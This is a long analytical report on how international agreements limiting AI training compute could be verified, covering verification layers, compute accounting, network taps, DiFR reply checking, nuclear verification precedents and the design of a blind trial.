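Adding a second verification layer helps less if both layers share a weakness. Suppose both rely on the same list of accelerators, and the operator has a 30 percent chance of falsifying the list without anyone noticing. If that happens, both layers fail. If each layer detects 60 percent of hidden runs overall, the pair detects only 69 percent.

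Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If six independent layers each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, an honest operator has a 26 percent chance of facing at least one that year. To limit these, the verifier could wait until two layers agree before acting, but for the original pair this would reduce detection from 84 percent to 36 percent.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, which they call "largely independent". They define a fully implemented layer as one that covers all four subgoals and could verify compliance by itself.

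| Layer | Source of evidence | Weakness it may share with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records made by the accelerators | Compromised hardware, or tampering inside the operator's building |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | Tampering, or a compromised analysis cluster |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power draw, combined with replay of declared work | Tampering, or a compromised analysis cluster |
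| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who deliberately report a violation | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal a violation by mistake | A small, loyal team |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | A small, loyal team with good security |

Six independent layers that each detect 60 percent of violations would together detect 99.6 percent. But if the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, the six would be only as effective as two independent layers and detect 84 percent. The true figure probably lies between these, and nobody has measured how strongly the layers' failures are related.

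The layers can also strengthen one another, since people who know about chip tampering might report it. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, but a covert project could involve far fewer. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### Perfect attestation and perfect logs

Suppose attestation and logging both work perfectly at the illustrative facility. Nobody can forge a chip's report, and every log the operator submits replays exactly. The verifier still can't confirm that no undeclared run above 10^25 FLOP took place.

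Some chips may not report, because they are missing from the list or the operator says they are broken. The logs may also have gaps, for example when accelerators are idle between jobs or waiting for repairs.

The operator may also misdescribe the work. Suppose the logs show five separate training runs of 2.4×10^24 FLOP, with each run after the first starting from the previous run's final weights. Every log is accurate and every run is below the threshold, but together they are a single run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP. To notice this, the verifier has to compare each run's starting weights with the final weights of the others.

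Finally, the evidence covers only one building. If the operator split a run between two sites, the verifier would see only part of it.

### Accounting for the facility's capacity

Compute accounting combines these gaps into one total. The verifier starts with all the computation the facility could have done, subtracts the computation it can confirm, and compares the remainder with the threshold. At the illustrative facility, the hidden run needs 4.8 percent of the year's accelerator-hours. The gaps in this table are assumptions.

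| Gap in the evidence | Share of the year | Accelerator-hours | FLOP that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reported as out of service | 1.0% | 1.4 million | 2.1×10^24 |
| Time between jobs, with no log | 1.5% | 2.2 million | 3.1×10^24 |
| Scientific programs exempt from snapshots | 2.0% | 2.9 million | 4.1×10^24 |
| Declared work that may have finished early | 1.0% | 1.4 million | 2.1×10^24 |
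| Total | 5.5% | 7.9 million | 1.1×10^25 |

None of the four gaps is large enough on its own for the hidden run, and all of them may be innocent. Together they leave just enough room for it, so the verifier can't confirm the claim, even though no component has failed and nobody has evidence of cheating. An honest operator could easily end up in this position. The verifier could still confirm a claim that no run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because a run that large would need 48 percent of the year.

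The remainder also depends on how efficiently the accelerators could have worked:

unexplained FLOP = peak speed × best possible efficiency × time − declared FLOP

If the declared work fills the year at 40 percent of peak speed but a well-tuned program might reach 50 percent, 5.2×10^25 FLOP remain unexplained, which is enough to hide a training run of 10^25 FLOP but not one of 10^26.

The best possible efficiency is hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. They suggest two other ways to do the accounting. One estimates total operations from power draw, but training software often repeats operations to avoid storing their results, so the hardware does more arithmetic than the declared training requires. The other compares each job's power pattern with the pattern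 the declared work should produce. This would fail if an operator could finish the job in fewer hours without changing its power pattern, and Baker and colleagues call for tests of whether this is possible.

The methods can support one another. Power readings might confirm that the chips reported as broken were switched off, which would remove the first gap in the table and reduce the total to 4.5 percent. The verifier could then confirm the claim, but with a margin of only 0.3 percent of the year.

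### From network tap to verdict

Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the few attempts to describe a complete chain, from capturing evidence to releasing a result. It follows a single inference request through the system.

A group of servers sits inside a closed perimeter, and the two sides negotiate how many servers it encloses. The servers' only connection to the outside is a cable with a network tap. The tap copies customers' requests and the replies, and hashes this traffic in chunks. It is deliberately simple, with fixed circuits and no software, and cannot identify a prompt, a file or a reply. It doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden data, so the two sides record each hash's arrival time themselves.

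The hashes leave by optical fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy, which the operator checks against its own record of the traffic. A malicious tap could still hide a message in the light itself, for example in its timing, so the operator converts the signal to electricity and back to light before passing it on. Because the operator could alter the hashes during this conversion, a second splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's device for comparison.

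The operator keeps the traffic, or the means to regenerate it exactly, and writes a manifest that labels ranges of hashes, for example one range as a reply to a customer and the next as a file download. The labels help the verifier choose what to examine. Nobody has to trust them, because later checks can test them.

Perhaps months later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends the selection over a one-way link to a sealed evaluation room inside the facility. The operator must supply the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed for an exact replay, such as model weights, software versions and batch size.

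The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each reassembles the traffic, checks it against the hashes and the manifest, repeats the computation, and tests whether the work followed the rules. Repeating the computation requires fast accelerators, which neither side can fully trust. In Cankaya's solution, a small, simple controller holds the claimed result and sends only the inputs to the accelerator, so a compromised accelerator can't copy the expected answer.

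The clusters compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If they find no problem, the result can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked. If they find a problem, the result can list the hashes of the suspicious data.

Three events interrupt this process. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the challenge. If the replay gives a different result, either the declared details were wrong or something malfunctioned, and the two sides investigate. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. The verifier could abuse this last rule by making its own cluster fail on purpose, since each such failure can leak one bit of information. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of failures.

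### Which parts exist?

Cankaya believes that engineers could in principle assemble the system from existing products. But many of the connections are only specifications or assumptions.

| Connection | Status | What exists or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network cable to tap | Built for other purposes | The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture trading traffic in Frankfurt |
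| Tap to hashes | Partly built | Researchers have hashed data at high speed on simple chips, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product |
| Removal of hidden signals from traffic | Research prototype | Rice University researchers used a programmable switch; nobody has built a version with fixed circuits |
| Cross-checks between distrusting devices | Specified | Aviation and railways compare redundant computers, mostly to catch faults and not attacks |
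| Outgoing traffic to declared work | Assumed | Nobody has shown that an operator can explain nearly all the traffic |
| Recorded work to exact replay | Proof of concept | Cankaya's slow emulator reproduces a model with 4 billion parameters |
| Evaluation room to verifier | Unresolved | Cankaya hasn't settled where the verifier sits or how to secure the link |
| Mismatch to finding of guilt | Outside the design | Cankaya treats the investigation as partly political |

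The paper also leaves out how to install the equipment securely, and raises the question of how to supply it with power that the other side can't manipulate. Installation and power supply are routine in most data centres, but here either side could use them to compromise the system.

The design suits inference better than training. For inference, the perimeter can be as small as a few hundred accelerators, and the traffic that crosses it includes the prompts and replies. A large training run needs either a perimeter around every machine involved or taps on the much faster cables inside the cluster. Engineers are still testing whether they can split the light on those cables without disrupting the network.

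At the illustrative facility, a declared run on all 16,384 accelerators would put the whole building inside one perimeter. The tap would then record data going in and finished weights coming out, but nothing in between. If the system worked as intended, a hidden model's weights could not get out unnoticed, which would make a hidden run much less useful to the operator. But the operator's claim that no such run took place could still be false. Cankaya also considers total training computation too coarse a target, and wants evidence that identifies every individual piece of work.

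Two supporting mechanisms could narrow this gap. One is resource accounting, which compares the machines' capacity with the declared work. Cankaya was still waiting for others to publish research on it. The other is a memory wipe. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces under a tight time limit. A machine that kept a hidden model would not have room for all the random data, so it would have to fetch some from elsewhere, which takes longer. Wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their solid-state drives would take hours. The test fails if a nearby server can supply the missing data quickly enough. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has demonstrated a timing test over the network that can tell one server's memory from another's.

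### Three judgements of overall feasibility

Harack and colleagues expect rules on data-centre computation to become verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but that detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years. One scheme they describe for data centres requires specialised verification hardware in the buildings and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for confidential analysis. Their optimism about data centres therefore depends on someone building the hardware and the separate data centre.

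Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They could outline a plausible answer to every way of cheating they identified, so they believe all six layers could eventually work. But they expect that states could circumvent the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but their reliability is unclear.

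Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful about the near term. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, but they also say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They reconcile these claims by relying on physical access where the technology is immature.

This substitution works well for locating chips, but less well for finding out what they compute. The most promising physical method for the second task is Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit the connections between groups of 128 accelerators. The illustrative facility would have 128 such groups, each able to perform only 1.6×10^24 FLOP in a year, which is too little to complete the hidden run. If the groups couldn't train together, the verifier would not need to read any logs. However, the operator also couldn't use those machines for large-scale declared training.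 A facility that trains frontier models would therefore have to leave some accelerators unrestricted, and the verifier would still need evidence of what those accelerators compute.

The three studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. None describes a system that is ready to verify that an activity is not taking place when a state is determined to hide it. The studies differ mainly in their predictions about how much access governments will grant and how quickly the technology will improve.

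Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Baker and Harack reports, and Aaron Scher co-wrote the Harack report as well as his own with Thiergart. The Baker study draws on published literature and 18 expert interviews, and Scher and Thiergart also relied on literature and discussions with experts. If this small field shares a mistaken assumption, all three judgements could be wrong for the same reason.

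### Undeclared sites and distributed training

Instruments at declared sites can all work and still miss training at a hidden site. A building with 5,000 accelerators like those at the illustrative facility could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 58 days. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites of this size because improvements in distributed training may let several of them train one model together. They expect a state that wants to hide a run to spread it across sites, so the verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

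Even poor efficiency might not prevent this. If distributed training halved the accelerators' useful speed, the operator would need about 1,600 of them for a year. These could occupy 32 sites with seven servers each, which would be very difficult to find from satellite images or electricity use.

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips, which come from a narrow supply chain, rather than search for buildings. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. But a threshold of 10^25 FLOP makes tracking difficult too. One estimate put Nvidia's 2024 shipments of H100s at 1.5 to 2 million. An efficient run at that threshold needs 793 accelerators, about one in 2,000 of those chips, so the tracking system could lose very few. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it could lose about one in 200. Chips sold before tracking began would need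 a separate search.

Verification also becomes less effective each year, as chips become faster and more numerous and algorithms achieve the same results with less computation. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences. A verifier could therefore confirm compliance with a 10^25 FLOP limit perfectly, even as the limit gradually stopped preventing what it was meant to prevent.

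### When more assurance exposes more secrets

Collecting more evidence to account for unexplained time can make an agreement less likely, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to check that its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. This dilemma is worst when inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden activities happen side by side.

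The article places AI between missile silos and biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from other structures. Biological weapons are much harder to verify because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. An AI cluster is as conspicuous as a silo from the outside, but its machines, like the fermenter, can serve customers, researchers and the military.

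This objection applies especially to compute accounting. To explain more than 95.2 percent of the illustrative facility's year, the operator would have to document when its chips broke down, how quickly it repaired them, how efficiently it trained and when it started new projects. According to War on the Rocks, even a series of summary reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and outage patterns could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so the operator has to consider more than what a human inspector could work out today.

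Limiting the disclosure leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can cite to demand further inspections. The article's main claim is that these problems are linked, so progress on one can worsen another.

Cankaya's sealed room is a partial answer. It separates the verdict from the underlying data, and the operator can check everything that leaves. This comes close to what War on the Rocks calls "filterability", meaning the inspected side can confirm what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Some information would still escape. If the tap produces one hash per fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes reveals how busy the servers are, unless the operator adds dummy traffic. War on the Rocks regards filterability against a hostile state as unproven.

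The objection is weaker within one country, where a regulator can already demand confidential records and a company has fewer military secrets to protect from the regulator. Between rival states, the objection means that a technically better system could be politically harder to adopt.

### A precedent from nuclear disarmament

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran from 1996 to 2002. The two states had plutonium from dismantled weapons and were considering placing some of it under IAEA monitoring to show that it would not return to military use. Inspectors needed to confirm what was in the plutonium containers, but the shape and exact composition of the contents were secret.

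The engineers' solution was an information barrier. Detectors inside a closed system measured the radiation from a container, and a computer compared the measurements with agreed thresholds. The inspector saw only simple signals, such as a green or red light, and not the detailed measurements. The signals showed, for example, whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapon-grade and whether there was more than an agreed minimum.

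The principle worked in demonstrations. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian specialists a related system that measured a real weapon component without revealing the secret data. Russian engineers built their own version and demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

Inspectors never used the equipment to monitor weapon plutonium under the initiative. The parties had drafted a model agreement by 2002, but neither state brought an agreement based on it into force. By then both countries had new presidents, and the project had lost political support. The parties also had not decided which material to submit or who would pay, and a working instrument could not settle those questions.

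Both sides also had to trust the electronics. The inspector had to believe that the green light was genuine, and the host that the equipment wasn't recording its secrets. Cankaya describes two American designs that addressed this by keeping the equipment simple. CIVET ran jointly developed software on hardware that both sides could inspect, and TRIS used custom circuits for one specific comparison. Cankaya judges that three decades of such research have not produced mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. A cluster that replays AI training is vastly more complex than those chips.

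A green light from the barrier could confirm that a container held weapon-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a dismantled warhead. Even if every container had passed, the inspectors would not have known how many warheads either state had kept.

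## What have trials shown, and what would a convincing trial look like?

By December 2026, two organisations had described pilots that combine several verification components on working AI hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, England, is building a replay system. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed in which a red team attacks the mechanisms. Their public accounts cover plans and equipment but no results, so the best evidence still comes from experiments on single components.

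### The two pilots

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Amodo's own pilot and Lucid's testbed. The pilot runs on a rack of Nvidia H200s and combines network taps with DiFR, a method that checks a language model's replies by replay. Lucid's testbed uses H100 servers inside a research cluster.

| | Amodo | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The machines run an approved model and aren't training a new one | Three claims, the first about where the computing takes place |
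| Scale | One rack of H200s | Two servers with eight H100s each |
| Attacker | None announced | Independent red team with government funding |
| Published results | None in its account | None in its account |
| Who reports on it | Amodo and its head, Tom Milton | Lucid and Amodo |

The wording of Amodo's claim comes from Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), which also says that neither company's method can catch training in a hidden data centre. Amodo hasn't announced any outside testing. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton proposes that the UK's AI Security Institute review the pilot and perhaps try to disguise training as inference.

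Lucid has the stronger test design. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the institute that hosts the servers sets the test plan, and Lucid doesn't review it in advance. The publication rules are agreed before testing begins and cover failures as well as successes.

Its weakness is scale, because 16 accelerators would need about 50 years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed for the illustrative facility. So the red team can attack the mechanisms but can't carry out the violation that the operator's claim is about. Lucid Computing also has a site in Sunnyvale, California, for testing power, network and physical monitoring. Its *ai infra field guide* describes the site as one cabinet, with no guarantee of any GPUs.

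In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judged on 1 December that the technical tools weren't ready to deploy. David doesn't claim expertise and used AI agents for much of the research, but the two companies' accounts don't contradict that judgement.

### How DiFR checks a reply

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces "divergence from reference" (DiFR), a method for checking replies that a verifier can't reproduce exactly, because the verifier's GPUs or software round numbers differently from the provider's.

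A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A random seed determines the noise. For token i, with score ℓᵢ, noise gᵢ and a temperature setting T that controls how much the noise matters, the total is

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

A verifier who has the model, the seed and the text so far can calculate the same totals. For each token in the provider's reply, it then calculates

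gap = (highest total) − (total of the token the provider reported).

If the provider reported the token the verifier would have picked, the gap is zero. Suppose the verifier's two highest totals are 7.31 for "big" and 7.30 for "large". A small rounding difference could make an honest provider pick "large", for a gap of 0.01. A provider that secretly used a different model might report a token with a total of 5.00, for a gap of 2.31. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest providers produce.

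The verifier feeds in the finished reply and calculates the totals for all positions together, so it typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as it would if it wrote the reply again.

Another version, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. The provider saves a compressed copy of these values as it runs the model, and the verifier recalculates them. This version needs far fewer tokens, but it shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

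### How well DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 2,000 prompts. They ran each model honestly on two types of GPU and with different ways of dividing the work, then changed one setting at a time. In one test they stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, and in another they stored the cache (the intermediate results the model keeps for earlier tokens) in 8 bits.

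They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random altered batch of tokens looks more suspicious than a random honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for the largest model, using a version of AUC that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of up to 1 percent.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
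|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

Ten thousand tokens is about 20 long replies, so the method takes little compute for a verifier with access to the model. But the paper's headline result, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, covers all thresholds, including those with many false alarms. The restricted AUC values are not detection probabilities. If Karvonen and colleagues scaled them in the usual way, a value of 0.59 means the method detects about 18 percent of altered batches.

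The temperature change went undetected because the verifier allowed for several kinds of hardware that an honest provider might use, which widened the normal range of gaps. When the verifier used the same type of GPU and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

One honest configuration caused a more serious problem. When the largest model ran on Hugging Face software instead of the reference program, its average gap was 0.06, larger than the 0.05 for the model with 4-bit weights. A threshold that accepted the Hugging Face software would also have accepted the altered model, and the researchers left that software out of their main analysis. The parties therefore have to agree on acceptable software before the checks begin.

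Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that serve the same public model, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two companies' results were consistent with the precision they advertised, and the other three diverged more. Two of those three were using an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference. A verifier that treated every divergence as cheating would have wrongly accused those two companies.

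### What declared inference has to do with hidden training

None of these experiments included hidden training. DiFR is relevant to the operator's claim through compute accounting, because inference may take up much of the machines' time.

Suppose the operator of the illustrative facility declares a year of inference with 16-bit weights, enough to keep every accelerator busy. If it secretly served a version that took 5 percent less time, it would free about 7.2 million accelerator-hours, more than the roughly 6.9 million that the hidden 10^25 FLOP run needs. Detecting 4-bit weights or a compressed cache is therefore a way to detect spare capacity. Missing a small change in sampling temperature matters much less, because such a change doesn't free any computing time.

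DiFR also makes it harder to smuggle out a hidden model's weights in ordinary answers, because more than 98 percent of an honest provider's tokens match the verifier's exactly, which leaves few token choices for hiding a message.

The verifier can choose which replies to check from the network taps' record, so the operator can't submit only honest ones. But as with replayed training, a correct result doesn't show how long the work took, so the verifier still needs to measure how fast the declared model can run on those machines.

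Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because much of it is real inference. A model in training should gradually diverge from the declared one, but nobody has published a test of whether DiFR would detect such small changes. DiFR is also untested with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

### What 91 passed checks leave out

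The Weight Custody Manifest (September 2026), OPAQUE's standard for protecting model weights, shows why the number of passed tests can mislead. Under the standard, a server sends the key to the locked weights only if the hardware passes attestation, and in a form that only the attested software can open.

The customer's machine first asks a key server for a single-use challenge. Its CPU, and its GPU where required, then sign reports tied to that challenge and to a measurement of the running software. The server checks that the signatures are valid, that the certificates are valid and have not been revoked, and that the reports are fresh. If all the checks pass, it sends the key in a form that only the attested software can open.

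Help Net Security reports that the public test suite has 91 checks across four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. All use synthetic certificates, and none cryptographically verifies a GPU. The public demonstration runs the key server and the customer's software in one ordinary Python program, with a placeholder key.

These checks help find mistakes in the protocol's logic, but even another 900 of them wouldn't show whether the software correctly verifies a real chip's signature or whether an attacker has stolen the chip's key.

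OPAQUE says it also ran the full procedure on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, and that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs are better evidence than the synthetic ones, though OPAQUE did them itself. The identical output shows that the two builds behave alike, but both could accept the same forged report. FlashProve, a system Anthropic's developers built to prove which model wrote a reply, may have a similar gap. According to Help Net Security, the developers don't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match.

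### A ladder of trials

Engineers can arrange trials in order of how closely they resemble real verification.

| Trial | What success can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Bench test | The component works on known inputs | Its error rate in a data centre |
| Cooperative cluster | The components work together when the operator helps | Behaviour under ordinary faults, or against cheating |
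| Full production load, with faults and software updates | The false-alarm rate, the costs and the staff needed | The detection probability, since nobody has cheated |
| Blind trial with planted violations | Both error rates, for the kinds of violation planted | Detection of methods the planners didn't think of |
| Independent red team | Resistance to an attacker with stated access, time and money | Resistance to a stronger attacker |
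| Long run across several sites | Reliability over years, and detection of runs split between declared sites | Detection of undeclared sites |

The DiFR experiments were mostly bench tests. OPEN-1B, the public model whose training steps anyone can replay, goes a little further because many kinds of machine can reproduce them. Amodo's pilot should become a test on a small cooperative cluster, and Lucid is bringing in a red team before anyone has tested its system under a full production load. This order is sensible for finding flaws, because discovering a fatal weakness costs less on 16 accelerators than on 16,384. But the red team's results won't give a false-alarm rate for a large facility.

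A production trial should test software updates separately. When an operator installs new firmware, its chips' attestation reports contain new hashes. If the verifier's list of approved hashes is a day out of date, thousands of chips running legitimate firmware could fail attestation at once. An update to the inference software could also change the gaps that DiFR measures. The verifier would then have to recalibrate its threshold without giving the operator a period in which anything passes.

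A blind trial also keeps the verifier from choosing a test after seeing which one works. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that occasionally picked at random between the model's two most likely tokens. Their standard averaging test missed the bug in the largest model, but an alternative that counted only rare, large gaps detected it with 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several tests side by side. A verifier in a real inspection wouldn't know in advance which test would work, and each extra test could add false alarms, so a fair trial fixes the whole set before anyone sees the data.

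### A trial for the illustrative facility

The trial would test whether verification can meet the goal suggested earlier for checking the operator's claim. It should have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, and produce a false alarm in no more than 5 percent of years when the operator is honest.

Planting full-size violations would be far too expensive. To support a 95 percent detection probability with 95 percent confidence, the verifier would have to catch 59 out of 59 planted violations. Those runs would cost about $820 million in accelerator time and occupy the whole facility for almost three years.

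Smaller violations can replace most of the full-size ones, because detection by random sampling depends on the share of accelerator-hours misused. The organisers could divide the facility into eight sections of 2,048 accelerators and the year into 52 weeks, giving 416 small trials. Each section-week would represent a year at the whole facility. A planted violation would cost about $33,000 and use 4.84 percent of the accelerator-hours in its section-week, the same share as the hidden run uses of the whole facility's hours in a year.

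The trial could last 18 months, in three phases:

1. For three months, the operator does only declared work. The verifier measures how often honest samples fail and sets its alarm rule.
2. For the next 52 weeks, a referee plants violations in 124 randomly chosen section-weeks. Neither the verifier's analysts nor the staff who answer their questions know which ones. Ordinary faults continue, and the operator installs at least two firmware updates.
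3. In the last three months, the referee may start one full-size, 18-day run at any time.

The 124 violations should be disguised in several ways, such as training mislabelled as inference, small weight updates mixed into real inference, undeclared data in a declared run, and training during supposed repairs. With 31 violations of each kind, the verifier would fail the trial if any one disguise always worked. Catching all 31 of one kind would still support only a 91 percent detection probability for that kind.

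The alarm rule depends on the results of the first phase. If 1 percent of honest samples fail, the verifier could take 250 samples in each section-week and raise an alarm when seven or more fail. It would detect about 99 percent of violations, assuming it recognises every one it samples, and raise false alarms in 1.4 percent of honest section-weeks. If 3 percent of honest samples fail, the same rule would raise false alarms in 62 percent of honest section-weeks. At either failure rate, the second phase needs 104,000 samples, so software has to do nearly all the checking.

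Both sides would agree on the pass marks before the trial begins.

| Test | Pass mark | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| 124 planted violations | At most 2 missed | Detection of at least 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence |
| 292 honest section-weeks | At most 8 false alarms | A false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence |
| Full-size run | A finding before the run ends | The whole chain, including the investigation, worked once |
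| Red team | No repeatable attack goes unnoticed | Resistance to that team, with that access and budget |

These marks are stricter than they look. A system that detects exactly 95 percent of violations would probably miss about six of the 124 and fail. The rule with 250 samples would meet the first two marks about 88 percent of the time if its assumptions hold. How strict to be is partly a political choice, as it was in the 1963 test-ban talks. Governments would find it easier to agree on the standard before they know whose system has failed.

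The red team would work separately during the second phase, with sole possession of 20 servers for six months. Its attacks shouldn't count towards the detection rate, because a team that finds one reliable attack can repeat it as often as it likes.

Before the second phase, the referee would publish the pass marks, the analysis program and a hash of the schedule of violations. Within three months of the end, it would publish every missed violation and false alarm, and a reason for each section-week left out of the analysis. It could withhold details that would help an attacker for another six months while engineers fix the flaw, but it would still have to disclose the failure by the original deadline. If the verifier changed its alarm rule partway through, the count would restart.

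The planted violations and the full-size run would cost about $18 million in accelerator time, excluding staff. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million (roughly $20 million) on technical research into AI verification for international agreements, and that only about 15 engineers work on it full time. He acknowledges that the company he runs would benefit from more funding. Even so, such a trial is clearly beyond the field's present resources.

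Passing the trial would be strong evidence about this facility with these disguises and software versions. It would be weaker evidence about a full year of operation, because faults within one week may be more alike than faults spread over a year. Small violations may also leave different traces from large ones, so the trial includes at least one run at full size.

### Two rivals testing a method together

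Even an excellent trial in one country might not convince its rival. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with a treaty signed in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country set off a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's specialists measured it, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. Two years later the treaty came into force with new verification procedures. Milton calls the experiment key to developing and adopting nuclear verification technologies.

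Each side took measurements on the other's territory with instruments it trusted, and both could compare their results for the same event. In an AI version, each country could bring its own network taps and replay machines to a facility in the other, and the two teams would check the same workloads.

The comparison has limits. The 1988 explosions were announced, so the experiment tested measurement and not the detection of cheating. The host of a nuclear test also can't easily alter the signal from the explosion, while an AI operator controls the machines, the network and most of the records. In a joint AI experiment, each side would therefore need to plant violations and try to hide some from the other.

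A country can rehearse part of the verification process alone. Milton notes that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to test whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. He suggests doing the same at British data centres and wants international experiments in 2027. The first experiments could be small, with two eight-GPU servers in each country running a public model on public data. Both sides could then practise hiding and finding training without exposing anything valuable.
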